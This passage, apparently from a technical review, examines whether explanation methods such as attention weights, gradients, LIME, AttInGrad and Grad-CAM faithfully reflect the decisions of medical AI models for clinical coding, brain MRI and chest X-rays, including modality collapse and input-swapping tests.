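|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original attention weights clearly pick out informative words, while the alternative weights do much worse. For anaemia, the two sets are equally useful, so a user would have no reason to prefer one set of highlights to the other. However, this test measures whether the words help a second model predict the label, and a word can do that even if the original network did not use it. Remove-and-retrain tests have the same weakness.

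Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the learned weights aren't shown to be meaningless just because other weights exist. Jain and Wallace's more modest conclusion, that nobody should assume a highlighted word caused the prediction, also holds. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this more directly on reviews and questions from the web. They removed items from the attention layer, highest weight first, until the network changed its decision. Removing only the highest-weighted item left the decision unchanged in more than 80% of documents. In ten of 16 networks, ranking items by gradient instead of attention changed the decision with fewer removals in over half the documents. Ranking by attention multiplied by gradient often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

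### Human evidence for billing codes

Medical coding is a harder case, because a summary may have a dozen codes and each needs its own explanation. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published MDACE, a set of 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III in which professional coders marked the text that justified each code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) reports that MDACE contains 9,499 evidence spans, averaging about two tokens each. One team of coders marked only enough text to justify each code, while the other marked all the evidence in the document, which came to roughly three times as much.

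The two teams' annotations also often differed. They assigned 331 identical codes in the 118 notes they both annotated. By Beckh and colleagues' strict criterion, the shorter evidence was contained in the complete evidence for only 55 of these codes. Part of the mismatch between the text a model highlights and the text a human marks may therefore reflect disagreement among annotators about what to mark.

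Edin and colleagues used the shorter annotations in the study that found LIME and KernelSHAP too slow for full notes. They trained a modified version of PLM-ICD, the transformer-based coding model described earlier, ten times with different random seeds. They then compared the tokens each method highlighted in 61 test summaries with the spans that humans had marked. Attention had an average F1 of 36.6%, compared with 31.6% for input times gradient and 0.4% for random scores.

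The two methods tended to make different mistakes, so Edin and colleagues multiplied them. Their method, AttInGrad, gives token n the score

s_n = A_n × ‖X_n ⊙ ∂f/∂X_n‖

Here A_n is the attention weight on token n for a given code, X_n is the token's embedding, and f is the model's output for that code. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting vector. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient term of 0.1, while "endocarditis" has 0.2 and 0.8. Attention alone ranks the comma first, but AttInGrad multiplies the two values, which gives 0.05 for the comma and 0.16 for "endocarditis", so it ranks "endocarditis" first.

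AttInGrad reached an F1 of 41.5%. It left 3.0% of codes unexplained, with no score above the threshold for highlighting, compared with 21.1% for attention weights. Edin and colleagues chose the threshold using annotated notes, so even AttInGrad needs some evidence spans marked by people before it can highlight anything.

The F1 scores measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, Edin and colleagues masked tokens in the notes and computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency. AttInGrad did clearly better than attention on both. It also beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but was slightly worse on sufficiency, which means it gave low scores to some tokens the model relied on. The tests therefore don't show that AttInGrad is more faithful than the gradient methods.

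### Why punctuation lights up

Attention often highlighted what Edin and colleagues call special tokens, which contain no letters or digits, such as asterisks, brackets and line breaks. Special tokens made up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of those in the spans that humans marked as evidence.

This fits their suspicion, described earlier, that the encoder stores information about a diagnosis at punctuation marks. Models trained with different seeds can store this information in different places, which could be why their attention explanations vary so much. The F1 of attention explanations had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds, compared with 1.2 for input times gradient.

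Across the ten seeds, attention and AttInGrad explanations were less plausible and less comprehensive when more of their top five tokens were special tokens, with correlations of about −0.7 to −0.9 for each method. The comprehensiveness result matters more here because it comes from masking tokens in the note itself. If the punctuation marks had been important as input, masking them would have lowered the output. The evidence fits the storage hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because nobody traced the information through the encoder.

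Edin and colleagues also set the scores of all special tokens to zero, and in a separate experiment trained the model to align its attention with the human spans. These are the F1 scores in percent, with standard deviations over seeds where available:

| Method | Usual training | Special tokens set to zero | Training on evidence spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 40.2 ± 3.9 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
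| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | – | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 42.4 ± 2.4 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |

Ignoring punctuation improved attention's scores about two thirds as much as training on evidence spans did. Training on spans hardly helped the gradient methods, whose scores should also have risen if the model had learned to rely on the coders' evidence. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that this training mainly repaired the attention weights without changing the model's underlying logic. Training on radiologists' boxes raised the same concern.

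Edin and colleagues also tried three ways of making the model less sensitive to irrelevant words. One penalised large gradients, another added harmful noise to the embeddings during training, and the third trained the model to predict the codes with about 90% of the input masked. F1 changed by −2.2 to +1.5 points, depending on the training and the explanation method. They conclude that robustness training makes explanations more plausible, but most of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. They couldn't establish whether the models had stopped using irrelevant words.

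Their best combination, AttInGrad with the masking strategy, had a sufficiency score (lower is better) about half that of attention in the model trained on evidence spans. This doesn't show that its explanations are twice as faithful, because the scores come from two different models and the work on Normalized AOPC showed that raw scores can't be compared across models.

### Better annotations and newer tests

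An overlap score can be low because the human spans are incomplete. Coders who see "hypertension" five times in a summary may mark it only once. Beckh and colleagues examined AttInGrad highlights from two of Edin and colleagues' trained models and found that the highlights often covered several mentions of the same diagnosis, such as four mentions of hypertension. In roughly 80% of cases, the better model's highlights included at least one token that the coders had marked. When there was no overlap, two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the highlights still expressed the same evidence as the human span.

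Other mismatches are harder to judge. The models sometimes highlighted a drug along with the disease, for example "acyclovir" with "shingles". Beckh and colleagues point out that a drug doesn't establish a diagnosis, since doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions. But a classifier can easily learn the association, and a faithful explanation should then highlight the drug, even though the overlap score would count this as an error. Only a test that masked the drug name could show whether the classifier used it.

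More than a third of the 586 cases in this evaluation involved codes that the models had failed to assign. The evaluation left out codes that the models had assigned wrongly, because no human evidence exists for them. A coder who reviews the software's suggestions sees these wrong codes, with highlights that nobody has scored, but doesn't see the missed ones.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, also criticise MDACE because its coders assigned codes from scratch, so the codes often differ from those the models were trained on. They therefore annotated 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV with their existing codes. Their dataset has about 36 spans for 15 codes per summary, compared with 14 spans for 12 codes in MDACE. Its spans are also longer and include indirect evidence, such as medication.

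One study used attention to explain three models that assign medical codes to clinical notes (CAML, which uses convolutions, LAAT, which uses an LSTM, and PLM-ICD). To test faithfulness, it either kept only the most-attended tokens or removed them, then measured precision, the share of a model's five or eight highest-ranked codes that were correct. When only the 200 most-attended tokens were kept, 11% to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and about 25% on the full set. Those tokens therefore contained much of the information PLM-ICD needed to assign the right codes.

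Removing the most-attended tokens lowered LAAT's precision the most. PLM-ICD lost less precision, and on some datasets it lost less than CAML. Li and colleagues attribute this to its pre-training, which may help it extract information from the remaining text. It could also mean that PLM-ICD's attention weights did not highlight evidence the model was already using. Both tests track correct codes, so they provide little evidence about why a model assigned a wrong one.

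Agreement with the human annotators was very low. With 200 tokens selected, the three models had F1 scores of 3.1% to 5.0% for exact token matches. The scores were probably low partly because so many tokens were selected. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code on average, so if the program selected 200 tokens for each code, even a selection containing all 13 would score only about 12%. With 50 tokens, PLM-ICD reached 9.5% in a test on the 50 most common codes.

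Gemini 2-Flash, an older Google language model, scored much higher, at 30.1%, when asked to find the passages that supported a given code. Giving it annotated examples from five notes raised its score for hypertension from 27.0% to 53.8%. The passages Gemini finds may help a human coder, but they can't explain PLM-ICD's decision, because Gemini had no information about how PLM-ICD reached it. Gemini would look for supporting text even if PLM-ICD had assigned the code because of an irrelevant phrase.

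Li and colleagues also used Gemini's passages to train other models. When they trained PLM-ICD to match its attention to the passages, its overlap with the annotators' spans rose by about one point and its coding accuracy hardly changed. They also trained a different kind of model, which labels passages with codes and takes its predictions directly from those labels. Its F1 for exact matches with the human spans was 26.5%, compared with 4.1% for PLM-ICD, but its F1 for coding, averaged over codes, was 53.5%, compared with PLM-ICD's 61.1%. This model can't predict a code without marking a passage, but the passage doesn't show why the model gave it that label, which may depend on words elsewhere in the note.

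### LIME on discharge summaries

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME on a transformer that predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital longer than the median. The study used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. For 20 of these, the researchers deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one by one. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions, then barely changed after the third or fourth. Deleting random words had a weaker and more gradual effect.

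At least the top words on LIME's list therefore affected the model's prediction. A display that highlights all ten words in similar colours would exaggerate the importance of the rest. But the curve may also flatten because deleting the first words has already lowered the prediction so far that further deletions can't lower it much, however much the later words contributed to the prediction for the original note.

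Many of the 200 highest-ranked words from these summaries looked meaningless, including underscores, numbers, "and", "no" and "Your". After Miok and colleagues filtered out such tokens, the list contained "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". They regard the unfiltered list as a weakness of LIME. That list is less plausible, but it may accurately show what the model uses. The curators of MIMIC-IV replaced names and dates with underscores, and the notes from a long stay probably contain more of these, so a model that predicts length of stay could well use underscores. Filtering would then hide this shortcut and leave only the words that a urologist expects to see.

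In a third demonstration, they wrote a short note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions with random words missing. The model gave 86 of these (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One of them began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and scored 0.778, although much of the clinical information was missing.

LIME fits its weighted sum to such fragments, so its scores partly describe how the model behaves on text that no doctor would write. But high confidence alone doesn't make an explanation wrong, because the model's output should stay high if it didn't rely on the missing words. The example is also flawed because the model was trained on data from patients with kidney stones, and even the intact note about chest pain was unlike that data. Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME may select different words each time it runs, but they did not measure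 how often this happens.

### Can a model manage without the human evidence?

Evidence spans would be a better standard for explanations if models needed the same text as people. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on cancer pathology reports, using 99,125 rationales, which are short extracts that give evidence of where a cancer began. Data oncology specialists had marked them while correcting the output of an automatic coder. The rationales averaged 13.6 words and covered about 4% of their reports.

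Metzner and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on rationales alone, on reports with the rationales removed, and on full reports. All the models then had to classify full reports into 69 cancer sites:

| Training text | Accuracy | F1 averaged over sites |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 |
| Reports without the rationales | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |

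Removing the human rationales hardly affected accuracy, so the rest of the report must contain clues to the cancer site. These may be repetitions of the diagnosis, related findings or accidental features of the report. As in other tests that retrain the model, the result shows what information the text contains, but the model trained on full reports may still have used the rationales.

The model trained only on rationales may have scored low because these short extracts leave out information needed to classify a report. It was also trained on extracts of about 14 words but tested on full reports of about 550 words, and this difference might have lowered its score even if the extracts contained everything relevant.

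Adding rationales to the training data improved accuracy only slightly. Metzner and colleagues started with a model trained on 87,252 reports, which had an accuracy of 0.885. Adding 96,679 rationales as separate examples raised it to 0.888, while adding the same number of full reports instead raised it to 0.903. A second, more elaborate transformer improved from 0.900 to 0.904 with rationales and to 0.908 with reports. When the researchers added rationales for only ten common cancer sites, the results were inconsistent and overall performance generally fell.

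Rationales did increase the overlap between attention and the specialists' highlights, but additional reports had almost the same effect in one of the two attention layers tested. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. The rationales again made the explanations more plausible, but overlap doesn't show that the model relied on the highlighted words.

### Phrases, negation, repetition and length

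Deleting a word from a note can change the note's meaning, while covering part of a film usually does not have that effect. For example, deleting "chronic" from "chronic kidney disease" leaves "kidney disease", which is a different finding. Token scores also split the phrase into parts that a reader may not be able to interpret. Miok and colleagues recommend explanations based on phrases or medical concepts, and a perturbation test can likewise mask the whole phrase at once.

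The same problem affects single words when the software splits them into tokens. In the models that Beckh and colleagues examined, "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals became nine tokens, and neither model highlighted the relevant ones. A model might also highlight only "pirin" in "aspirin". Highlighting the whole word makes the display readable but hides how much the scores varied within it.

Negation is more dangerous. Deleting "no" from "no pneumonia" reverses its meaning, so the model's score for pneumonia should rise. Occlusion therefore gives "no" a negative value, which correctly shows that the word counted against the diagnosis. Attention and AttInGrad never produce negative scores, so they may highlight both words in the same colour, and a reader who skims the note could take the phrase for evidence of pneumonia. Comparing highlights with human evidence spans won't reveal this error,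 because coders mark text that supports a code, and a ruled-out diagnosis has no code.

Replacing "no" in "no pneumonia" with a mask token avoids stating the opposite, but the resulting phrase is still ambiguous. A more informative test would compare three versions of the note: the original, one without the whole phrase, and one that says "pneumonia" instead. If the original and the "pneumonia" version get the same score, the model is not using the negation, regardless of which words are highlighted.

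When a note repeats a diagnosis, a test needs to mask every mention together, including abbreviations such as "HTN" for hypertension. If it masks one mention at a time, each may appear irrelevant, as in the earlier example of heart failure. The drug that treats the disease may also need to be masked, because the model could infer the diagnosis from it. Masking more terms removes more text, so the test also needs to compare the drop in the model's output with the drop from masking the same number of unrelated words.

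Some statistics make weak methods look better on long notes. With around 2,000 tokens, even a small correlation between two rankings is statistically significant, and the correlation was significant for every note in Jain and Wallace's clinical tasks. Most of those tokens are irrelevant to any one code, so agreement on their order is weak evidence of agreement on the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention and gradients might agree well on the top few words even though their full rankings do not.

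The model may also receive only part of a long note. Miok and colleagues cut their summaries off after 1,024 tokens, while Edin and colleagues allowed 6,000. In the discharge summaries that Beckh and colleagues analysed, the coders who marked only the necessary evidence found most of it near the beginning and the end. If the software drops the end of a long summary, the input may lack the final diagnosis. A faithful explanation will then highlight something else, and a reader who sees the complete note needs to know where the model's input ended.

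## Do explanations agree across methods, scan types, images and text?

When two saliency methods mark the same part of a film, both maps become more convincing, but neither is necessarily faithful, because the methods can share a flaw. If a model takes several inputs, such as four MRI sequences, the map should give the most weight to the sequence the model depends on most. A map that does so can still mark the wrong place within that sequence. When a model links a film to a sentence in the report, it should highlight the region that the sentence describes. A match is evidence that the model connects the two only if a different sentence would have moved the highlight.

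### Different methods on one image

Researchers usually compare two maps by rank correlation or by overlap. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the two maps rank all the pixels by importance. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. Each background pixel counts as much as each lesion pixel, so two maps that are similar in the black air around the chest can score well even if they differ in the lungs.

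Overlap measures keep only the highest-ranked pixels, and the result depends on how many they keep. Two random maps have an expected IoU of about 0.05 if each marks 10% of the image, but 0.33 if each marks half. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, plots where two methods disagree, and its plots also depend on a threshold. A low threshold turns faint differences into wide areas of disagreement. Some comparisons first reduce each map to a single number. Chapagai and colleagues compare how strongly Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP concentrate on the chest, so two maps could get the same score while marking opposite lungs.

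*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) applied the same three methods to a pilot set of blood smears. Between pairs of methods, the average rank correlation was 0.52 and the average IoU was 0.58, so two marked areas of equal size would share about 73% of their pixels. Grad-CAM matched the annotated parasites better (an IoU of 0.79 for one species and 0.73 for the other) than it matched LIME (0.63) or SHAP (0.57). This makes its maps plausible, but doesn't show which of the three methods best reflects the classifier.

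Disagreement between explanation methods is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods, tested on four benchmarks, had median rank correlations below 0.5. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, states that LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients frequently contradicted each other.

Methods often disagree because they compute different things. For the note that mentions heart failure twice, occlusion gives each mention 0 and the Shapley value gives each 0.5, and both are correct by their own definitions. Attention and gradients probably rank the words of a discharge summary differently for a similar reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats disagreement as informative only if the methods share a baseline, a way of removing features and the other choices that define the score. It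 advises users to check first that both methods explain the same output and score the same features.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. On a network with a pooling head, Grad-CAM and the class activation map agree because of how they are calculated, so the second map adds no evidence. Guided backpropagation and input times gradient may agree because both reproduce edges in the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found a shared error of this kind in MedGemma, a vision-language model, by covering one patch of a film at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changed. Raw attention, attention rollout, attention times gradient and integrated gradients all correlated negatively with the size of that change, at −0.18 to −0.28 across three versions of the model. A user who took a vote among the four methods would have mistaken their shared error for confirmation. Occlusion is an imperfect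 standard, but no fill they tried for the covered patches produced a positive correlation. On a second set of films, the correlation for raw attention was close to zero, so its maps there were uninformative but not systematically wrong.

### Four MRI sequences in one network

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) tested 16 saliency methods on a network that distinguishes low-grade from high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The network takes four MRI sequences: T1, T1 after injection of a contrast agent (T1C), T2, and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain. Its average accuracy was 88%.

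To measure how much the network relied on each sequence, they calculated Shapley values with the sequences as players and test accuracy as the payout. They filled missing sequences with zeros and measured accuracy for all 16 subsets. With only two sequences, for example, accuracy might be 0.50 with neither, 0.85 with T1C alone, 0.60 with FLAIR alone and 0.88 with both. T1C's Shapley value would then be the average of 0.85 − 0.50 and 0.88 − 0.60, or 0.315, and FLAIR's would be 0.065.

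Jin and colleagues then added up the positive saliency on each sequence and used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by Shapley value. Four sequences form only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. Most methods that produced a separate map for each sequence got the order roughly right, though results varied widely. The Shapley ranking is an imperfect standard because it reflects accuracy over the whole test set, whereas each map concerns a single patient, for whom FLAIR may have been decisive. It also relies on brain scans with sequences replaced by zeros, which are off-distribution inputs.

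Their second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), also takes account of location:

MSFI = Σ_m φ_m × s_m / Σ_m φ_m

Here φ_m is the importance of sequence m, and s_m is the share of the saliency on that sequence that falls inside the tumour. For the patient data, they recalculated φ_m by erasing only the tumour region from each sequence instead of the whole sequence. If T1C has an importance of 0.8 and FLAIR 0.2, and 60% of the saliency on T1C and 10% of the saliency on FLAIR fall inside the tumour, the MSFI is 0.50.

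MSFI does not measure how a map divides saliency between sequences, because s_m is a share of each sequence's own saliency. A map with 99% of its saliency on FLAIR and 1% on T1C would still score 1 if all of it lay inside the tumour. Only the comparison of orders would show that this map emphasised the wrong sequence.

On patient scans, MSFI measures plausibility, because it is based on the assumption that the network should use the tumour. Jin and colleagues therefore built synthetic scans with artificial tumours, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The tumour's shape always matched the label on T1C, but only 70% of the time on FLAIR. They trained a second network on these scans, then tested it on scans where the T1C and FLAIR shapes conflicted. It was right 99% of the time when the T1C shape matched the label and never when the FLAIR shape did, so it relied on T1C. For this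 network, MSFI is the share of T1C saliency inside the tumour.

These are the results for six of the 16 methods, with higher values better throughout:

| Method | Order of sequences (τ) | MSFI, patients | MSFI, synthetic | Removal test | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
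| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

The removal test is a deletion test that compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting in a random order. LIME did best of all 16 methods on this test but nearly worst on the synthetic scans. The two tests used different networks, which may explain part of the conflict. No method reached 0.5 on the synthetic scans, but scoring against a mask of the whole tumour may be too strict, because the label depended on the tumour's shape and a faithful map could concentrate on the outline and extend past it.

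Grad-CAM cannot rank the four sequences because it produces only one map. The network merges the sequences in its first layer, so they are no longer separate in the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM works. Jin and colleagues had to copy the same map onto all four.

Six neurosurgeons, five still in training, rated how well the maps of two patients' scans matched their clinical judgement. One praised a map for finding the tumour on FLAIR but marked it down for not prioritising T1C. The raters agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On average they preferred SmoothGrad, which scored almost the lowest on the synthetic scans. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the maps were completely faithful and used them to decide whether to accept the network's suggestion.

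Researchers still use single Grad-CAM maps for such networks. *A Tumour-Aware Multimodal Framework for Explainable Prediction of IDH Mutation in Gliomas* (2026) presents one for a correctly classified patient. The map lay mostly within the tumour, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model relied mainly on the tumour rather than healthy tissue. One map that overlaps the tumour can't establish that, and it doesn't show which sequence mattered.

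Other studies do give a value for each sequence. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026) averages the class token's attention over the patches of each sequence and tests whether the averages differ. A significant difference shows that the model attends to the sequences unevenly, but not that its output depends more on one of them. *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) describes a model that writes pathology reports. It gives similar internal weights for the model's inputs but warns against reading them as causal measures of importance.

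*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) computed separate SmoothGrad maps for two MRI sequences, FLAIR and MPRAGE (a T1-type sequence), in a network that outlines lesions. FLAIR had a larger effect, consistent with most such lesions having better contrast on FLAIR. The network's scores also depended on the healthy tissue around a lesion, so the sequence and the lesion's location did not fully explain them.

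### The wrong lung

Some models learn from films paired with their reports and can highlight the region that corresponds to a sentence. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2022), in *That's the Wrong Lung!*, tested GLoRIA, then one of the leading models of this kind. GLoRIA turns each word into a vector t_i and each part of the film into a vector v_j, and calculates the attention from word i to part j as

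a_ij = exp(t_i · v_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(t_i · v_k / τ)

Here τ is a constant that controls how concentrated the attention is. Averaging a_ij over the words of a sentence gives the map for that sentence.

The test data linked report sentences to boxes around the parts of the body they mention. GLoRIA's maps had an AUC of 0.69, so a random pixel inside the box received more attention than a random pixel outside it 69% of the time. McInerney and colleagues changed the sentence but kept the original box. If "small right pleural effusion" becomes "small left pleural effusion", the highlight should move to the other lung and the score should fall. The score barely changed, even when they substituted a random sentence from another report. It fell clearly only when they replaced the boxes with boxes from other X-rays.

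The maps therefore depended mostly on the film and very little on the sentence. Many sentences in chest reports refer to the lungs, and the boxes are large, so a map that highlights the same conspicuous area for every sentence will often be right. A radiologist who rated 50 maps gave them 3.1 out of 5 for covering the relevant region, 1.8 for precision and 1.7 for how intuitive they were. A precision score of 2 meant that 20% to 40% of the highlighted area was relevant.

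McInerney and colleagues retrained the model on another collection of films and tried several remedies. The table shows how well the maps located the boxes, and how often the model could tell a film's own sentence from a random one:

| Training | Localisation AUC | Right sentence chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without changes | 0.56 | 83% |
| 30% of words masked | 0.61 | 82% |
| Half of clinical terms masked | 0.55 | 82% |
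| Option to attend to nothing | 0.57 | 82% |
| Only sentences about abnormalities | 0.56 | 77% |
| Fine-tuned on 30 annotated examples | 0.64 | 80% |
| Random sentences (control) | 0.39 | 51% |

The radiologist gave the best ratings for precision and intuitiveness to the model with an extra vector, which can receive a word's attention when no part of the film fits. Without this vector, the attention must sum to one over the film, even for a sentence such as "no change since yesterday". McInerney and colleagues noticed that maps which failed often highlighted edges or corners, possibly because these served as neutral places for the attention. Software could also use the attention on the extra vector to decide when to show no map, since the vector received less attention when the film contained an abnormality.

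Swapping left and right had the most effect on the model fine-tuned on 30 examples, followed by the model that was allowed to attend to nothing and the model trained on abnormalities. All three still responded less than they should. The unmodified model was best at choosing the correct sentence, so accuracy on that task was a poor guide to how well a model responded to the swap.

Later methods produce one map for the image and another for the text. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduces one such method, M2IB. It adds noise to a layer of the image encoder and searches for the smallest amount of information that keeps the image's vector similar to the text's, then does the same for the text. On chest X-rays, M2IB had an IoU of 22.6% with radiologists' boxes, compared with 21.6% for plain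 gradients and 5.6% for Grad-CAM.

They also kept only the highlighted parts of one input and measured how much its similarity to the other fell. Of the six methods, M2IB did best for films, while RISE did worst for films and best for text. The researchers suggest that RISE does well on short texts because it can try nearly every combination of words. A method that works for one half of an image-text model may therefore fail for the other.

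Current models can also confuse left and right in their answers. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on locating a lesion on brain MRI. Presenting the images in reverse order changed GPT-5.4's answer in 22% to 28% of cases and Gemini's in 10% to 14%. The study tested answers, not saliency maps, but a map for such a model needs the same check. It should change when the lesion's side changes and stay the same when only the presentation changes.

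### When the text decides

A model with two inputs may rely almost entirely on one of them, which researchers call modality collapse. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) defines collapse as occurring when a model with only one of the inputs does about as well as the full model. In most studies, the dominant input is the text.

Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026), in *Cross-modal triage network*, built a model that sorts chest X-rays into four levels of urgency, using the image and the indication, which is the referring doctor's short note giving the reason for the examination. They measured agreement with the labels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises errors by the square of their distance in levels. The model scored 0.934, a separate network given only the text scored 0.940, and one given only the image scored 0.449.

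The model still produces a heatmap of the film. It uses the text vector to assign attention weights to 64 patches, combines the weighted patches into an image vector, and predicts urgency from the image and text vectors together. A radiologist judged 54.3% of 116 heatmaps acceptable. But the attention weights always sum to one, so the heatmap doesn't show how much the image vector affects the predicted urgency.

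Suppose the words "rule out pneumothorax" add 3.0 to the score for "urgent" and the image vector adds 0.1. The map could still put 90% of its weight on the collapsed lung. It would correctly show which patches formed the image vector, but a reader who took it as an explanation of the urgency score would wrongly conclude that the score came mainly from the image.

Ghulam and colleagues' scores show that the text alone is enough to reproduce the labels. They don't show that the combined network makes no use of the film, because the three scores come from separately trained networks. The researchers sometimes hid the text during training to force the network to use the film. Testing whether this worked would require withholding the text or the film from the finished network.

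The labels may explain some of the text's success. A program extracted 14 findings from the radiologists' reports, and fixed rules turned these into urgency levels. The text-only network predicted the findings with an AUC of 0.9985, which is surprisingly high because its input was the indication, which the referring doctor wrote before anyone had interpreted the film. The labelling program may also have read the indication. Agnihotri, Ketabi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Multi-modal Data for Improving Generalizability and Explainability of Disease Classification*, warn that using a full report as input is circular if the labels come from the same report. Ghulam and colleagues used only the indication to avoid this problem, but the result suggests that some of it may remain. On 100 films, a radiologist's own assessment had an agreement score of only 0.10 with the labels and 0.14 with the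 model.

Images can dominate too. In *A Transformer-based representation-learning model with unified processing of multimodal input*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) combined chest films with the patient's complaint, age, sex and 92 laboratory results to identify eight lung diseases. The AUC was 0.924 with all inputs, 0.882 without the laboratory results, 0.860 without the complaint and 0.543 without the film. For one patient with chronic lung disease, the film also received nearly 80% of the attention. The AUCs and attention weights both indicate that the film mattered most, although one patient's attention weights are weak evidence about other patients.

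### Removing or swapping an input

Removing a whole input tests directly whether a model needs it, but removing only one can mislead. Take a model whose output is 1 when it reports pneumonia and 0 when it doesn't, for a patient whose film and text both indicate pneumonia:

| Input | Text decides | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
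| Film alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the film leaves the output at 1 both when the output depends only on the text and when either input is enough. A tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude, in the second case, that the model can't read films. With two inputs, running all four combinations distinguishes the three models. Adding inputs quickly increases the number of combinations, but also provides more information. *Loud or Silent?* (2026) tested a model with a heart ultrasound, an ECG and simulated laboratory values. The average error was 9.7 with ultrasound alone, about 8.3 with ultrasound and either other input, and 11.3 with the ECG and laboratory values together. The other two inputs therefore could not replace the ultrasound, but they could partly replace each other.

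*UniMod* (2026) used such tests to detect and reduce a text shortcut. After ordinary fine-tuning, one medical model had an AUC of 0.91 from text alone and 0.33 from images alone, which is worse than guessing. Training the model to support a diagnosis from each input independently reduced the gap to 0.06. The paper notes that these tests show which input a decision depends on, but not whether the model uses a legitimate sign within that input.

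A missing film is also an unusual input, and the result depends on how the model responds to it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced the film with a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the film then answered "no" whenever they answered at all. Their accuracy on such inputs would depend largely on how often "no" was correct.

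Swapping in another patient's film avoids this problem, because the new input is still a normal chest film. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions, choosing a film with either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. They also covered the region that a radiologist had marked, or an equally large region elsewhere, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that changed:

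| System | New film, same label | New film, opposite label | Marked region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO (film only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, so no map of the film could explain its answers. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the film was replaced with one that had the same label as when the new film had the opposite label, so its answers depended on the film but didn't track the finding. Too few of its answers qualified for a reliable covering test. The first four systems do use the film, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new film had the opposite label.

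RAD-DINO's results help interpret the last two columns. Its only input is the film, yet covering the marked region changed just 6.3% of its answers. The film may contain other evidence for the finding, or the score may fall without crossing the threshold between "yes" and "no". A small effect from covering the lesion is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the image, but a small effect from replacing the whole film with one of the opposite label is strong evidence.

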